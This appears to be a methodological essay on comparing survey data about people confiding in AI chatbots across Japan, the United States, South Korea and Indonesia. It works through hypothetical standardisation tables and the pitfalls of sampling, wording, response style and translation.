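Shibuya reported that 12% of Japanese users confide in AI and that confiding is associated with a sense that AI isn't human, and suggested a possible reason, which is that people don't expect a machine to judge them. Any one of these could hold in another country without the others.

A hypothetical country might differ from Japan only in that more of its users see AI as non-human or feel that it reasons as they do. People there who think about AI in a given way would confide in it just as often as people in Japan who think about it the same way.

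| Group | Share who confided in Japan | Users per 1,000 in Japan | Users per 1,000 in the hypothetical country | Number who would confide there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither quality | 8.9% | 828 | 500 | 44 |
| Similar reasoning only | 16.8% | 109 | 200 | 34 |
| Non-humanity only | 40.7% | 38 | 150 | 61 |
| Both | 52.5% | 25 | 150 | 79 |
| All users | 12.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 218 |

The share of people who confide is 12% in Japan and about 22% in the hypothetical country, even though people in each of the four groups have the same chance of confiding in both countries. The odds ratio between the top and bottom groups is also the same, at 11.35. Someone who saw only the two national figures would probably conclude that people in the hypothetical country were more open by temperament.

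The typical person who confides in AI would also be different. In Japan, 61% of those who had confided in AI perceived neither quality, but in the hypothetical country only 20% would. The 22% figure is rough because it depends heavily on the two smallest Japanese groups, which had 91 and 61 members. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19% to 24%.

Another country could also have the same national figure as Japan but no link between seeing AI as non-human and confiding in it. This would happen if 12% of every group confided in AI.

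A link between two factors can also depend on who is surveyed. Tokyo's government found that 66.6% of children with worries used generative AI, compared with 44.6% of those without, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Children's Use of Generative AI Rises from 37.5% to 60.8% in a Year* (2026). The survey covered children from about age eight to 17, and older children used AI much more and had poorer mental well-being. Age may explain some of the link, so researchers who surveyed only 17-year-olds in another country could find a weaker one.

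Even when people in different countries confide in chatbots at the same rate, their reasons may differ. In *Indonesia Gen-Zers turn to AI for mental health support* (Pinandhita, 2026), a 26-year-old in Jakarta called ChatGPT a "cheap therapist". Her monthly subscription costs about 300,000 rupiah (roughly $17), half the price of an hour with a psychologist. Cheaper counseling might draw her away from the chatbot but would do little for someone in Osaka who is hiding a secret from colleagues. Not everyone finds AI free of judgment, either. A report from Elon University found that 17% of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes said they often or sometimes felt judged after talking to it.

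### Three polls on confiding

In 2026, news outlets reported that 27% of people in the United States, 70% of young job seekers in South Korea and about six in ten members of Generation Z in Indonesia used AI for personal matters. These figures came from three polls that had little in common, although the South Korean site iNews24 put the American and Korean figures in the same article.

| | United States | South Korea | Indonesia |
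|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Elon University, with YouGov | Jinhaksa Catch, a recruitment platform | DiRi, a digital literacy charity |
| When | May 2026 | August 2026 | August to December 2025 |
| Who answered | 4,031 adults who use the internet | 1,110 Generation Z job seekers | 402 people born between 1997 and 2012 |
| What counted | Using AI for any of seven purposes in the past six months | Ever having shared worries or feelings with AI | Having confided personal issues to a chatbot |
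| Result | 27% | 70% | 59.4% |

Elon University described the 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. But by far the most common of the seven purposes was to amuse or entertain oneself. Multiplying 27% by the shares in the university's detailed results gives much lower figures for anything close to confiding.

| | Share of the 27% | Share of all online adults |
|---|---|---|
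| Used AI for entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Agreed that they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI | 50% | 14% |
| Had told AI things they would not tell other people | 39% | 11% |
| Used AI to discuss feelings or things on their mind | 32% | 9% |
| Used AI for companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |

The estimated share of Americans who confide in AI therefore ranges from 9% to 27% within a single survey. Of the 27%, 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator, and only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. That 11% is about 3% of online adults, which is hard to reconcile with the Korean headline.

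The problem with the Korean figure is its narrow sample. Nam (2026), in *Gen Z turns to AI for personal advice*, reports that 70% had shared personal concerns or feelings with AI and that 58% used it several times a day. Cheon (2026), in *70% of Gen Z Job Seekers Have Confided Worries to AI*, adds that the 70% refers to job seekers who use AI. They answered through a QR code, so the sample includes only people who came across the code and wanted to answer. Jobs and careers were by far the most common subject (69%), as one would expect from people looking for work. Among those who had confided in AI, only 40% (about 28% of the sample) had raised relationships with other people, and 10% had raised their looks or self-esteem.

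Even the trend in South Korea is unclear. Asiae's *Better Than Friends... 73% of Generation Z Share Concerns with AI* reports an earlier poll by the same platform, in which 73% of 1,592 job seekers said they had shared concerns with AI instead of with people and 14% had never used AI. If the 73% is a share of all respondents, about 85% of users had confided in AI, and that share fell by about 15 points by 2026. If it is a share of users only, the share fell by three points.

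Most of the Indonesian sample lives on Java, which has a little over half of the country's population, and a DiRi researcher acknowledged that the results might not be representative. The personal issues respondents discussed with AI included education and future plans as well as mental health. In a regional survey covered by SAYS in *33% Of Malaysian Gen Zs Use AI As A Therapist*, 39% of young Indonesians saw AI as a confidant. That question is about how people regard AI rather than what they have told it, so both figures could be right. Still, the 20-point gap between the two surveys of young Indonesians is larger than the gap between the Indonesian and Korean headline figures.

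Age also affects the comparison, because the Korean and Indonesian polls left out older people. Elon University's figure for American internet users is 27% overall but 36% among those aged 18 to 29. Adjusting for age would not make the polls fully comparable, because the Korean poll covered AI users and the American one covered everyone online.

### Two estimates of AI use in Japan

Japanese surveys conflict even on how many people use generative AI. In a June 2026 interview survey, 30.8% of adults said they did, according to Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026). The communications ministry's online survey had put the share at 58.8% a few months earlier. Use can hardly have halved in that time, so the difference must come from the survey methods.

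The news agency approached 2,000 people aged 18 or older and got valid answers from 57.1% of them. Unlike the news agency, the ministry excluded people over 70. It also gave every age group the same weight and counted anyone who had ever used generative AI as a user. The published age figures make it possible to separate the effects of these differences.

| | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
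| Jiji Press, all adults | 30.8% |
| Jiji Press, equal weight for each age group, without people over 70 | 41.2% |
| Ministry, ages 20 to 69 | 52.2% |
| Ministry, ages 15 to 69 | 58.8% |

About 10 points of the 28-point gap come from leaving out the oldest people and weighting the age groups equally, and almost 7 come from including teenagers. The other 11 probably reflect question wording and the kind of people who join online panels. The two surveys agree almost exactly among people in their thirties (56% in both), so the remaining difference is in the other age groups, although the interview sample had too few people of each age to be certain.

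Figures for teenagers differ even more. The Tokyo survey found that 86.4% of 17-year-olds used generative AI in May 2026. A national survey by the Children and Families Agency, reported in Jiji Press' *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (2026), found that 46.2% of internet-using high school students had used it by late 2025. Tokyo isn't typical of the country, and use was rising quickly. The Tokyo questionnaire also gave the translation service DeepL as an example of generative AI, so a student who only used DeepL to translate English homework would count as a user.

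American estimates also conflict. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, described in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot. By May, 65% had used a large language model in the past week, according to an Elon University poll in Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026). The ministry's online survey found that 75.6% of Americans aged 15 to 69 had used generative AI. The gap between Japan and the United States therefore depends on which estimates are compared.

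| | United States: Pew, 49% | United States: ministry, 75.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: Jiji Press, 30.8% | US ahead by 18 points | US ahead by 45 points |
| Japan: ministry, 58.8% | Japan ahead by 10 points | US ahead by 17 points |

The United States leads Japan in AI use by 17 or 18 points, with an odds ratio of about 2.2, whether both figures come from surveys of the whole adult population or both come from the ministry's online panels. The close match is partly luck, since Pew asked about ever using chatbots and Jiji Press asked about using generative AI. But it shows why a comparison between countries can be sound even when neither country's figure is accurate. If the same method inflates both figures by a similar amount, much of the error cancels out.

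These conflicts also affect estimates of how many people confide in AI. Elon University's question about telling AI things one would not tell other people is close to the statement that Shibuya used. About 11% of online adults in the United States said they had done so, but Shibuya's 12% is a share of AI users. The equivalent American figure is about 16% if 65% of American adults use AI, and about 21% if 49% do. Both are closer to the Japanese figure than the 27% in the headlines, but the remaining gap could be four to ten points. The American estimates are also minimums, because Elon University asked the question only of people who had used AI for one of its seven purposes.

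Shibuya's figure has some support from within Japan. Of the generative AI users Jiji Press interviewed, 12.8% said they used it to express worries and complaints about love and work. The Consumer Commission's figure of 23.3% is higher, probably in part because its sample gave heavy weight to children and teenagers.

### Problems that remain when everyone answers the same questions

A survey that asks people in several countries identical questions avoids many of these problems. Translation can still affect its results, as can differences in response styles, standards of comparison, survey panels and chatbots.

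Response styles do differ between countries, but often only modestly. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) analyzed answers to 57 seven-point questions from more than 5,000 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often, and the Americans chose the ends of the scale more often. These differences were generally small and did not change how the countries compared on average. Response style therefore more plausibly explains the narrow gaps between Germans and Japanese in the cleaning robot study than the wide gap in trust in AI between Japan and the UK.

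The usual remedy is to compare people's ratings of a person and a chatbot within each country, but this doesn't correct for a tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale. In this invented example, people in both countries have the same feelings, but those in country B give answers half as far from the midpoint of 4 as those in country A.

| | Friend | Chatbot | Gap | Standard deviation | Effect size (d) |
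|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Country B | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Country B appears to care only half as much about the difference between a friend and a chatbot. A preference for middle answers could make people in Japan look more open to chatbots than they are. The effect size is the same in both countries because giving middle answers also shrinks the spread of answers. But as with the students in Canada, the effect size also depends on how much people disagree, so researchers should report the gap in ratings too. They can also avoid scales altogether, as Ge and colleagues partly did by asking people to choose between two descriptions of AI.

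People tend to rate themselves against their compatriots. This reference-group effect is hard to detect. A man of average height in the Netherlands might call himself tall if he had grown up in Japan. In *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) noted that experts on culture agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but that comparisons of questionnaire answers did not show this. The expected differences grew when the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with.

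In surveys about confiding, this effect would usually hide differences between countries. A woman in Japan who tells her friends more than most people around her do might agree strongly that she is open about her feelings, while an American who discloses just as much might consider herself private. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about specific acts, such as whether someone has told a chatbot about a debt in the past month, or by stating whom respondents should compare themselves with. Heine and colleagues also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds in the same country than between people in different countries. Folk, Wu and Heine's study of students in Canada has an advantage here because the students presumably had similar standards of comparison.

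A translated word can cover more or less than the original. The Korean poll asked about *gomin*, which can mean anxiety about a job interview or about a marriage. Many researchers check for such problems by having someone translate the questionnaire back into the original language, as Seaborn and colleagues did with a scale on attitudes to technology. Back-translation can reveal a wrong word, but it often misses one that is slightly stronger or weaker.

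Researchers can also test whether a questionnaire works the same way in each country, a property called measurement invariance. Two bathroom scales can both measure a change in weight correctly even if one always reads two kilograms too high. Similarly, a questionnaire may be good enough to compare relationships between attitudes across countries, such as whether anthropomorphism goes with enjoyment of chatbots, but not to compare average scores. Those relationships may also differ between countries. In the study of the robot iCub, animist beliefs were associated with different views of the robot in East and West.

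Using the same survey company doesn't guarantee similar samples. Seaborn and colleagues recruited through SurveyMonkey in Japan and the United States, but 11 of the 64 Americans were aged 18 to 24, compared with none of the 71 Japanese participants. Setting the same quotas for age, sex and education helps, but the samples can still differ if an online panel attracts technology enthusiasts in one country and bargain hunters in another.

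A better remedy is to draw several samples in each country. A gap between countries means little unless it is larger than the spread between samples from the same country. For AI use in Japan, that spread was about 11 points even after adjusting for age. The ministry's gap of about 19 points between Japan and Germany is well above that, but a gap of five or six points would fall within the spread.

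People in different countries also have different chatbots in mind. In the American survey, 83% of those who used AI for social or emotional purposes had used ChatGPT, 7% had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and almost none had used Doubao, a chatbot popular in China. A comparison of Chinese and American attitudes therefore partly compares products. Researchers can give everyone the same chatbot, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did, but that chatbot may not be available everywhere or work equally well in every language. Testing two or three chatbots in each country would show whether a national difference depends on the chatbot.

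### What a single country can establish

Comparing people within one country avoids most of these problems. Shibuya's respondents all read the same Japanese sentences, came from one sample and had access to the same apps, and their standards of comparison were probably similar. Translation and national response style therefore can't explain why those who saw AI as non-human confided more than those who didn't.

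A finding from a single country can also disprove a universal claim. The psychologist Douglas Mook made this argument in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), using Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth-covered model of a mother even when a bare wire one provided the milk. Laboratory monkeys may not be typical of wild monkeys, but the result still counted against the theory Harlow was testing, that infants become attached to their mothers only because they provide food. If a theory held that people always confide more in machines that seem more human, one sound exception in Japan would show that the rule has limits.

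Experiments in one country can also test causes, as Zhao and colleagues did by randomly assigning ChatGPT users to give up AI. Testing whether the effect on loneliness would be as large in Japan would require a Japanese sample.

This defense is weaker for Shibuya's survey than for an experiment, because nobody assigned people to see AI as non-human. The survey shows that the link exists in one Japanese sample, but it is only weak evidence about the cause.

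Researchers in another country could still use the Japanese rates. They could measure how many AI users there fall into each of the four groups, apply the Japanese rates to predict how many confide in AI, and compare the prediction with survey results. If the prediction were 22% and the survey found about 22%, differences in how people see AI would be enough to explain the gap with Japan. If the survey found 12%, the rates within the groups would have to differ, and researchers would need to look for the reason in that country.
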